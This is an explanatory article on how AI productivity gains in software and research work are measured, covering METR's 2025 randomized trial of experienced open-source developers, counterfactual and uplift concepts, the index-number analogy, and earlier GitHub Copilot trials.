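# Measured and self-reported productivity gains from AI in software and research work

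## What a claim of faster research says, and three ways to measure speed-up

Software developers and researchers now do much of their work with AI systems. Some use chat assistants, which answer questions and draft text, and many use coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. People who work with AI usually report that it makes them much faster, but researchers who have checked these reports have often found smaller gains. In the best-known check, sixteen experienced programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of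 Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

The same disagreement appears in claims about research, including alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Settling it requires knowing which quantity each claim is about.

### What a compression claim asserts

A compression claim says that research was done in much less time than it would otherwise have taken. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that the company had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The compression factor is the time the progress would otherwise have taken divided by the time it took, or about two in Anthropic's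 case.

METR could not directly measure how long the work would have taken without AI, so it made an estimate from Anthropic's past. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR compared the company's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's staff already had AI tools for much of that earlier period, so the comparison is between heavier and lighter AI use, and other things changed too. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain. It also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster by comparison. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

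A twofold speed-up also means little until the reader knows what has doubled. People who talk about faster research may mean any of four quantities.

The narrowest measure of speed-up is the time one task takes. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up by a factor of 1.8. The result is clear for this one task, but its baseline is an older AI model, so it doesn't show how either group would compare with people working without AI.

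One person's total output is a broader measure because it covers everything the person does, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try next. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. Suppose coding fills a third of someone's week, AI doubles its speed, and nothing else changes. The old week's work now takes five sixths of the time, so the person's overall speed-up is 1.2. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives general bounds for a worker who spends time sensibly. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *β*, total output rises by a factor between 1/((1−*s*) + *s*/*β*) and *β*. The lower bound applies when the other work is indispensable, and the upper bound applies when the worker can drop it and do only the work that AI speeds up. For this coder, the range is 1.2 to 2.

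Counts of what a person produces can mislead as well. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

An organisation's shipped output need not rise with the output of its programmers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but only part of the gain carried through to the software the firms produced. With coding agents, the obstacle was review, as colleagues took longer to check the code, sent more of it back for revision and wrote more comments on it.

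Research pace, the speed at which a whole laboratory or field makes progress, is the broadest measure. It depends on computing power and data as well as on people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) distinguishes the inputs to AI research, the process that turns them into better models, and the improvement in the models themselves. In the Anthropic assessment, staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while scores on the company's index of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) grew at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. These numbers have different baselines and measure different things, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Infobae reports that METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a speed-up for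 one person is not the same as a speed-up for the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

### Estimating what would have happened without AI

The difficulty McCandlish describes affects all four quantities. Measuring what AI did means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI, and nobody can observe both for the same piece of work. For example, a programmer who has fixed a bug with an AI tool cannot go back and fix it for the first time without the tool.

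The easiest way around this is self-report, in which workers imagine how the same work would have gone without AI. METR (2026), a survey of technical workers published in May, warns that people answer such questions unreliably. It cites METR's 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. The perception gap is the difference between the speed-up people report and the speed-up researchers measure on the same work.

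A randomized trial assigns jobs by chance, so people don't have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial listed real jobs that their projects needed, and the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because a coin flip doesn't depend on how hard a job is, the jobs in the two groups should be about equally hard, given enough of them. The time people spend on the jobs without AI then gives an estimate of how long the other jobs would have taken without it.

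The order of these steps matters because programmers with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review before they are merged). Counts of lines or pull requests then rise although no more work gets done. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining each task before the coin flip and timing it.

Even a randomized trial can give a distorted result if the tasks included differ from those left out. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect. When METR repeated its experiment, starting in August 2025, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take him twenty. The largest gains were therefore missing from the data, and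 METR judged that its new estimate was probably too low. Selection can also make gains look larger than they are. Records of chatbot sessions contain only the tasks for which people chose to use a chatbot, and people choose it more often where it helps more.

Chance also adds error, since another set of coin flips would have given a different result. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how large this error may be. Researchers usually construct it so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95 out of 100 such ranges would contain the true value. For the 19% slowdown, the interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. It only narrowly excludes zero, but it is far from the 20% saving that the developers thought they had made. METR (2025) therefore regarded the evidence for the perception gap as stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. In the repeat experiment, returning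 developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, so a large speed-up and a slight slowdown both remained possible. These intervals account only for chance, so they don't include any error from tasks that developers never submitted.

### Turning percentages into factors

Trials tend to report percentage changes in time, while surveys and company reports describe people as "2x" or "10x" as fast, so comparing them requires a conversion. Becker and colleagues define their effect as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus one. They concede in a footnote that "speedup" is loose wording, because speed is a rate and they measure a change in time. The speed factor is 1 divided by (1 + the change in time).

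| Change in time with AI | What a 100-minute task takes | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| −24% (what the developers forecast) | 76 minutes | 1.32x |
| −20% (what they believed afterwards) | 80 minutes | 1.25x |
| +19% (what METR measured) | 119 minutes | 0.84x |
| −50% | 50 minutes | 2x |
| −90% | 10 minutes | 10x |

On a 100-minute task, going from a 1.25x speed-up to 2x saves a further 30 minutes, and so does going from 2x to 5x. When the claimed speed-up is high, a small error in a worker's estimate of how long the task would have taken without AI can therefore cause a large error in the claim. Developers in the 2025 trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI, but the measured factor was 0.84, so they overstated their speed by about half.

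Averaging speed factors can also mislead. If AI halves the time for one of two one-hour tasks and doubles it for the other, the speed factors are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, which looks like a gain. But the two tasks together now take two and a half hours instead of two, so the true factor for the pair is 0.8.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The comparisons so far have kept the tasks the same with and without AI. Outside an experiment, people who have AI start to do different things. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguished three measures of how much AI helps such a person. It calls each one an uplift, the factor by which AI raises a worker's speed or output.

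- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the mix of tasks that the person did before AI was available.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the tasks that the person does now would have taken without AI.
- Value uplift is how much more valuable the person's total work is with AI, once they have changed which tasks they do.

Under certain assumptions the three come in a fixed order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

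In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours a day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's work, four documents and four pull requests, used to take eight hours and now takes 4 + 2 = 6, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. Value uplift depends on how the work is valued. METR uses the square root of documents times pull requests, which is higher when the two are balanced. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

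The order follows from what else the engineer could have done. With AI, the old mix of work takes only six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of everything, which would be worth a third more. An engineer who picks a different mix must think it at least as good, so value uplift is at least 33%. Without AI, the new mix takes twelve hours, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two thirds of it, worth two thirds as much. The engineer chose the old mix instead, which must have been worth at least that, so the new day is worth at most one and a half times the old one, an uplift of at most 50%.

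*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out several assumptions that the argument needs. It assumes that the worker has a fixed amount of time, divides it to get the most value, and knows how long each task takes. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything yields twice the value (the value function is homogeneous of degree one) and that AI makes no task slower.

In this example the bounds are close together because AI has cut the time a pull request takes by only half. In METR's second example, AI cuts that time from five hours to one, while a document still takes an hour. Spending four hours a day on each kind of work, the engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day, and now finishes four of each. Uplift on old tasks is 8/4.8, or +67%. Uplift on new tasks is 24/8, or +200%. Value uplift, by the same square-root formula, is 4/1.79, or +124%.

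An engineer can correctly say that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, even if AI raised the value of that work by much less than three times. METR's survey of technical workers found a median gain of 3x for speed, but medians between 1.4x and 2x for value.

Value uplift depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If every pull request in the first example needs its own document, the engineer can do only five and a third of each, and all three measures are +33%. If the two are worth the same and interchangeable, the engineer writes sixteen pull requests and no documents. Value doubles, uplift on new tasks is also +100%, and uplift on old tasks is still +33%. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another.

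### The same problem in the cost of living

Economists have long faced the same problem in measuring how much better off a fall in prices makes people who respond by buying different things. Here, the hours a task takes are its price, and the working day is the worker's income. Comparing the cost of the old basket of goods at old and new prices gives the Laspeyres index, and doing the same for the new basket gives the Paasche index. The economist A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that, under conditions like those above, the true change in the cost of living lies between the two. Uplift on old tasks is the reciprocal of the Laspeyres index, and uplift on new tasks is the reciprocal of the Paasche index.

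Cunningham illustrates the danger with a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Most people spend almost nothing on gold, so measured by their old basket of purchases, they gain almost nothing. Suppose they then start spending 1% of their income on things made of gold. Those purchases would have cost a whole year's income at the old price, so measured by their new basket, they are about twice as rich. Neither figure is a sensible measure of how much better off they are.

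METR lists reasons why the order of the three measures may not hold for real workers. People divide their time according to the uplift they perceive, which may differ from the real uplift. They may use AI on a task where it slows them down today in order to learn for later. There is no standard way to divide work into tasks, and it is hard to motivate people to maximise their productivity. Uplift on new tasks can also be lower than uplift on old ones. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and starts spending seven hours a day on pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is still 33%, but the new day's work, two documents and seven pull requests, would have taken only nine hours without AI, an uplift of 12.5%.

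People do make mistakes of that kind. The developers in the 2025 trial could ignore the AI tools on any task where they expected no help, but they mostly used them and lost time. The ordering assumes accurate beliefs, which these developers did not have. The inequality is still a good guide to whether a question is likely to produce a high or low estimate, but it does not guarantee that a measured number is a lower or upper bound.

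### Cadillac tasks

The upper bound is loosest when AI makes it easy to do something that nobody would have done before. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it easy. The name comes from Cunningham, who compares the effect of AI to selling a Cadillac at the price of a Toyota while the prices of all other cars stay the same. Toyota drivers switch and get a better car, but they don't save the price of a Cadillac, because they would never have paid it.

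For example, he supposes that he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take him eight hours by hand, a speed-up of roughly a hundred. By the new-task measure, he does sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he would not have spent eight hours a day on reviews without ChatGPT, and he guesses that his real gain is much less than a doubling.

Cunningham and Whitfill give a similar example from one of their own lives. He began to build personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt, which took minutes instead of months. They call the gain in value modest because he had built almost nothing of the kind before. That alone shows only that an app was worth less to him than months of work, so the gain could still be large. The stronger evidence is that earlier tools had already greatly reduced the time needed and he still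 had not built any, so an app was probably worth less to him than that shorter time too. In their model, uplift on new tasks can exceed value uplift by any factor when someone did none of a task before and does a lot of it now.

They suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth stays modest, but neither author has counted them. Time saved also doesn't show how useful a task is when AI has made it practical for the first time. An interactive dashboard that a researcher would never have built by hand may add little to a project, while an experiment that was out of reach for the same reason might be the most useful part of it.

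The evidence on software and research work comes from sources that handle these problems differently:

- Randomized trials time people on set tasks with and without AI. They cost a lot, and they get harder to run as fewer people agree to work without it.
- Surveys are cheap and can ask about value directly, but every answer contains a guess about the counterfactual.
- Logs of AI sessions cover an enormous range of real work, though only the part that people brought to the AI, and somebody still has to estimate how long it would have taken otherwise.
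- AI developers publish figures on their own staff. These come closest to the work that compression claims are about, and the companies decide what to release.
- Company and GitHub records (GitHub is the site where much of the world's code is kept) show what programmers merge and what firms ship. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the literature, treats merged pull requests as a measure of volume rather than of productivity in the strict sense.
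- Studies of research work itself, such as METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script, look at the right activity but cover few tasks.
- Economic models connect faster coding to research pace, and their results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution that the modeller assumes.

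## METR's 2025 randomized trial of experienced developers

METR's 2025 trial measured how long single tasks took one kind of programmer with one generation of AI tools. The data cover February to June 2025, but the developers did most of the work in February and March. They used AI mainly through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and mostly chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents were still very new. Domenic Denicola, one of the sixteen participants, notes in an essay about the trial that Anthropic released the first preview of its agent, Claude Code, on 24 February, and that Cursor had made its own agent mode the default only five days earlier. When METR repeated the trial later in the year, it already got different numbers.

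### How the trial worked

Becker and colleagues looked for programmers who knew a large code base well by searching GitHub for its most popular projects, posting in online forums and asking professional contacts. Fifty-one developers completed a first survey, and the researchers then dropped those with too little history on their project or too little time. Sixteen remained in the results. All of them worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The average participant had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 changes.

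For each developer, the trial went as follows:

1. The developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that looked likely to take more than about two hours.
2. For every job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without it.
3. A simulated coin flip made each job "AI-allowed" or "AI-disallowed".
4. The developer worked through the jobs in any order. On AI-allowed jobs, any tool was permissible, including none at all. On the others, developers had to do without generative AI but could still use search engines.
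5. The developer submitted the code as a pull request. Another developer usually reviewed it, and the participant made any changes that the reviewer asked for.
6. The developer wrote down the active working time before and after review, and usually recorded the screen as well.

Participants finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed, which took two hours on average. METR gave them subscriptions to Cursor Pro, the paid version of Cursor, and a half-hour introductory call that included basic training. Before the trial, 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor.

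METR paid the developers $150 an hour. A bonus for each finished task would have rewarded speed, but METR feared it would also lead developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

### Turning task times into one percentage

A simple comparison of the two groups' average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but part of that reflects harder work, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder jobs in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast that those jobs would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Chance easily produces a difference of that size.

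Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others:

log(actual time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

"AI allowed" is 1 for AI-allowed tasks and 0 for the others. The coefficient δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and β measures how much longer or shorter an AI-allowed task took than an AI-disallowed task with the same forecast. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

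The forecasts serve here as a measure of difficulty, so they do not have to be accurate. If every developer forecast half the true time, the error would only change α. The forecasts are useful as long as jobs with longer forecasts tended to take longer, and they did. The correlation between forecast and actual time (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.59 on AI-disallowed tasks and 0.64 on AI-allowed ones. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome could not influence them. Including the forecasts removes much of the noise from mixing small fixes with jobs that take half a day, which narrows the confidence interval without biasing the result.

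The logarithms make the model treat AI as changing every task's time by the same percentage instead of the same number of minutes. They also limit the influence of a few extreme overruns. One of Denicola's AI-allowed tasks took more than four hours, about eight times the 30 minutes he expected. In logarithms, an eightfold overrun counts three times as much as a twofold one, whereas in minutes it would count seven times as much.

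The factor e^β equals the ratio of average times only if the errors are spread in the same way with and without AI. If AI made severe overruns more common, the true rise in average time would be above 19%. The paper's diagnostic checks suggested that the model's assumptions hold.

### The result and the forecasts

In METR's regression, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. AI-allowed tasks were slower at almost every point from the shortest to the longest, so a few long tasks don't explain the slowdown. Each group that METR asked to predict the result had, on average, expected a speedup.

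| Whose estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The 16 developers, forecast before each task | −24% |
| The 16 developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

The experts knew the study's design and the list of projects, and METR offered them up to $50 or $100, with more for closer forecasts. They also had a preliminary estimate that 25% of the developers had used Cursor, while the actual share was 44%. They thus expected a large time saving even from developers with less Cursor experience than the participants had.

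Becker and colleagues tried to make the slowdown disappear by changing how they measured it:

- Developers timed themselves, and they might have done so badly. When the authors used the length of the screen recordings instead, the slowdown was 25%, against 24% from self-recorded times on the same tasks.
- Reviewers had not finished with 27 tasks by the end of the study, so the authors filled in an average review time. They then tried an extreme assumption, adding an hour to one group's missing times and nothing to the other's, and afterwards the reverse. The slowdown came out at 14% in one case and 23% in the other.
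- For 25 early tasks, the authors had used a different method of random assignment. Without those tasks, the slowdown was 20%.
- A few developers failed to finish all their assigned tasks, and they might have skipped the hard ones without AI. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.

These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one decision in the analysis, but they cannot detect a flaw that affects every version of the data, such as an unusual choice of tasks.

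### Where the time went

Labellers watched 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the hours developers worked, and noted each developer's activity at a resolution of about ten seconds. METR discarded recordings with technical faults, forbidden AI use or large mismatches with the reported time, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose somewhat. On the AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. If those shares hold for the whole trial, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 15 minutes of review, clean-up and waiting, not counting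 time spent on prompts. To speed up such a job, AI would have to save more time than that on coding and searching. The shares are approximate because labellers started with the shorter recordings and developers often did not record small changes after review.

Developers used no AI on 16.4% of the labelled AI-allowed tasks, which the rules permitted. Labellers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings of AI-disallowed tasks, at least one of them apparently accidental.

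### Which explanations the authors tested

Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, including flaws in their own experiment, and looked for evidence on each in the recordings, surveys, interviews and subsets of the data.

| Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Likely to contribute (5) | Developers expected too much of AI; they knew the code very well; the projects were large and complex; AI output was unreliable; AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the project |
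| Undecided (10) | The experiment led people to overuse AI; the tasks were untypical; AI led people to do more than the task required; developers chose the order of tasks; heavy AI users stayed away; developers accepted lower speed for less effort; first drafts of pull requests were worse; participants used AI less well than most; waiting for output; tools did not get the best out of the models |
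| Unlikely to contribute (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

Misplaced optimism, the first of the likely reasons, can explain why developers kept using tools they were free to ignore, but it can't explain why the tools slowed them down.

The other four explanations concern the match between the tools and the work. In the second half of the study, developers rated how familiar each task was, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. AI did help where they lacked knowledge. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Reliability was also a problem. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had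 to make major changes to the AI code they used. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and doing it by hand. Another said the model lacked information about which unusual older cases the code had to keep handling, and that this was hard to put into a prompt.

Denicola's account shows how such extra work adds up. Since 2012 he has maintained jsdom, a JavaScript program of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser. When he had Cursor's agent write large numbers of tests, it ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, so he had to keep checking the output and refining his prompt. The agent would then write three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again, and he would have to restart it. Turning official web specifications into code also went worse than he expected. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, repeatedly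 added a constant that was not in the specification, apparently because older rules in its training data had such constants.

Early tests by METR, in which agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on tasks from some of the same projects, are consistent with this. The agents often got the core of the task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. These problems may not matter in a throwaway program, but the maintainers of these projects would not accept code that had them.

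METR warns against relying on any single explanation for the slowdown. Each subset contains few tasks, and comparing 21 sets of subsets will turn up some differences by chance. The experiment established the slowdown for this group, but the reasons are informed guesses.

### Objections to the trial

The trial had only 16 developers, and METR did not choose them at random. This does not bias the comparison between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without it, because each developer worked on both, so a slow worker added time to both groups. The interval describes how the estimate might vary if these developers' 246 tasks had been assigned differently. It doesn't account for how the estimate might vary with other developers. When METR also allowed for chance in who took part, the interval became somewhat wider. Its lower end is so close to zero that it would not have to widen much to include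 zero.

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, goes further, calling the error bars "made up". He holds that such statistics are useful only as part of a clear regulatory rulebook, though he finds some interesting ethnography (observation of how people work) in the trial. His complaint is weaker here than it would be for a study without random assignment, because the interval can describe the chance variation that random assignment introduces. His complaint is stronger if readers apply the interval to programmers in general.

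A more specific complaint is that most participants had little practice with Cursor, and that using it takes different skills from asking a chatbot questions. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks did not change the result much. Their evidence beyond 50 hours is very thin. At first, only one developer seemed to have that much experience, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him brings the estimated effect of AI for the experienced group to roughly zero.

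Denicola had used little agentic AI before the trial, partly because Google, his employer, forbids most outside coding tools. He still doubts that inexperience explains much, since he found agent mode easy to learn. He thinks developers who spend more time setting up their tools could get more out of them, but he judged that this would not be worth the time for nine tasks over a few weekends. Another participant, Quentin Anthony, advises in The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) that people start new chats often, match models to tasks and strictly limit their time with them. The trial rules out a quick gain from practice, but if habits like these matter, the benefit may take more than 50 hours to appear.

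The developers were unusually familiar with the code because METR designed the study around people who knew their projects well. METR says its results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in code the developer has never seen. Anyone who wants to apply the 19% slowdown to other programmers first has to argue that those programmers' work resembles the maintenance of a ten-year-old code base by one of its main contributors.

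Time is also a poor measure of productivity if AI-allowed work was better or more thorough. The task list was fixed in advance, but developers could still vary what each task included. They wrote more lines of code on AI-allowed tasks, though the difference could be chance, and one developer said he would not have put so much work into part of a task without AI. But developers who reported that AI had widened their tasks had a smaller slowdown than those who did not, the reverse of what one would expect if wider tasks had caused it. METR saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests. Changes after review took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without, a gap that could also be chance. Some of the extra time may have improved the work, but METR did not score quality on a scale, so the trial cannot show by how much.

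The choice of tasks might also have hidden gains from AI. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* of holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended work on new code was also left out because it was hard to define as a discrete task, although AI might have helped more with it. Becker and colleagues had asked for short tasks, and developers told them that the study tasks were smaller than usual. How much these omissions changed the result is unknown. The same participant found it plausible that AI had slowed the work in early 2025 but thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later.

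Denicola wondered whether the AI-allowed group was unlucky. Besides the task that overran eightfold, he used AI on a set of tests that took him 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the hour he expected. But he also misjudged AI-disallowed tasks in both directions, finishing one in 6 minutes instead of 20 and another in 90 instead of 60. He concluded that second-guessing the random assignment of individual tasks was pointless and that only the whole data set matters. That is sound advice, but even the whole data set gives only a rough estimate of the slowdown.

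METR estimates that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, which leaves four of the sixteen who were not. Those four may not be better at working with AI. Developers completed between 2 and 28 tasks each, so some would look faster by luck alone even if AI affected everyone equally. The trial doesn't rule out that AI speeds up some developers, but it offers only weak evidence about which ones.

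### The effect on speed and people's judgement of it

The trial gives stronger evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed than that AI slowed them down. Even if AI had made no difference, their estimate would have been off by 20 percentage points.

For this reason METR considered a headline about developers overestimating their speed-up, with less emphasis on the slowdown. It decided against this partly because the slowdown was a real, carefully measured result. It also worried that its staff might be overrating current AI, in which case a headline chosen to fit their expectations would mislead people. The slowdown was in some tension with METR's own finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was growing fast, which gave METR another reason to publish the slowdown prominently.

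Using the tools for weeks hardly changed the developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed. Their final estimate comes from a single exit survey question, which asked each person for one number covering all their tasks, with 2 meaning AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Poor memory may explain some of the error in that answer, but it cannot explain the errors in the forecasts that developers made before each task, or in those of the outside experts, which were further off.

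Denicola offers one reason why slower work might feel faster. He made a game of getting an agent to write a long series of similar tests with as little intervention as possible, and enjoyed this more than writing them himself. He noticed how much the false starts added up only when he reviewed his notes on each task. Other participants disagreed about whether AI made their work easier, but 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Some of them may have valued the easier work and mistaken it for speed, an explanation the paper lists as undecided.

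The developers could rank tasks by how well AI suited them, but they overestimated the time it would save across the whole ranking. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks for which they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. If this pattern holds elsewhere, workers' answers about where AI helps most are more reliable than their answers about how much it helps, but the subsets here are too small for confidence.

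Subtracting 40 points from every self-reported gain would also be a mistake. If the true effect is between 2% and 39% more time, the gap in this trial is between 22 and 59 points, and the trial covered only one group of experts using tools from early 2025. It doesn't show how badly people misjudge a large real gain, because few of these developers had one.

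## Other randomized trials, and why they have become harder to run

Before METR's 2025 trial, researchers who gave AI coding tools to a random half of a group of programmers had mostly found gains. Those trials took place between 2022 and 2024, when the usual tool suggested code as a programmer typed, and none of the ones described below tested coding agents. People still quote the results, however, and METR's slowdown looks less strange given how much the work and the measurements differed between trials.

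### Trials from 2022 to 2024

The most quoted number comes from an experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests anything from a few words of code to a whole function. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers through the website Upwork in May and June 2022, just before Copilot was generally released. They randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript, starting from a skeleton program and twelve automatic tests. The researchers timed each participant from receiving the skeleton until the code first passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $20 for those who took more than two and a half hours to $160 for those who finished within 30 minutes.

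Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a saving of 55.8%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. This means the Copilot group was 2.3 times as fast, with a range from about 1.3 to 9 times. The interval is wide because only 35 people in each group finished and their times varied enormously. Four people, all without Copilot, needed more than five hours, but the result holds without them. The averages leave out the 10 people with Copilot and 15 without it who didn't finish. People who give up on a task would probably have been slow at it, so leaving them out is more likely to have understated Copilot's benefit than exaggerated it.

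These programmers underestimated the gain. Those who had used Copilot thought it had raised their productivity by 35% on average, which would mean 26% less time, about half of what they saved. So perceptions can also be wrong in the opposite direction from the one METR found. But the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average answer, so the estimates may reflect what people expected of the product more than what they experienced.

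Three of the four authors worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Their figure came from one short exercise, but *Vibe Coding* describes it as the most repeated productivity number in the literature and adds that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether companies' programmers get more done in their ordinary work, which an exercise of this kind can't show. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer had each offered Copilot to developers in random order while deciding how widely to adopt it. Microsoft began in September 2022 and Accenture in July 2023, and both kept a control group without access for months. The manufacturer gave everyone access within about six weeks in the autumn of 2023.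 The final data cover 4,867 developers, and the main outcome is the number of pull requests each completed per week.

Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is clearly different from zero. A second Accenture trial was abandoned when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Including it lowers the overall estimate to 21%, but requires guessing who had used the tool.

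The 26% applies to people who took up Copilot, and many people with access did not. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and about 44% had done so after 29 weeks. Over that period, the developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, with a standard error almost as large. Cui and colleagues assume that the offer changed people's output only by getting them to use the tool. If so, the whole 3.9% came from the users. The offer raised the share of users by an estimated 18 percentage points on average over the period, so the gain per user is 3.9 divided by 0.18, or about 22%. The 26% comes from a refined version of this calculation that gives more weight to the weeks when use differed most between the groups. Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance errors, which is one reason the interval is so wide even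 with nearly 5,000 developers.

Less experienced developers seemed to gain more. At Microsoft, employees with less than the median tenure completed 39% more pull requests, compared with 13% more for longer-serving ones. Junior staff also appeared to gain more than senior staff, but the data are noisy and chance could explain the differences. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the pull requests, while at Accenture developers' attempts to turn their code into a working program succeeded about 17% less often.

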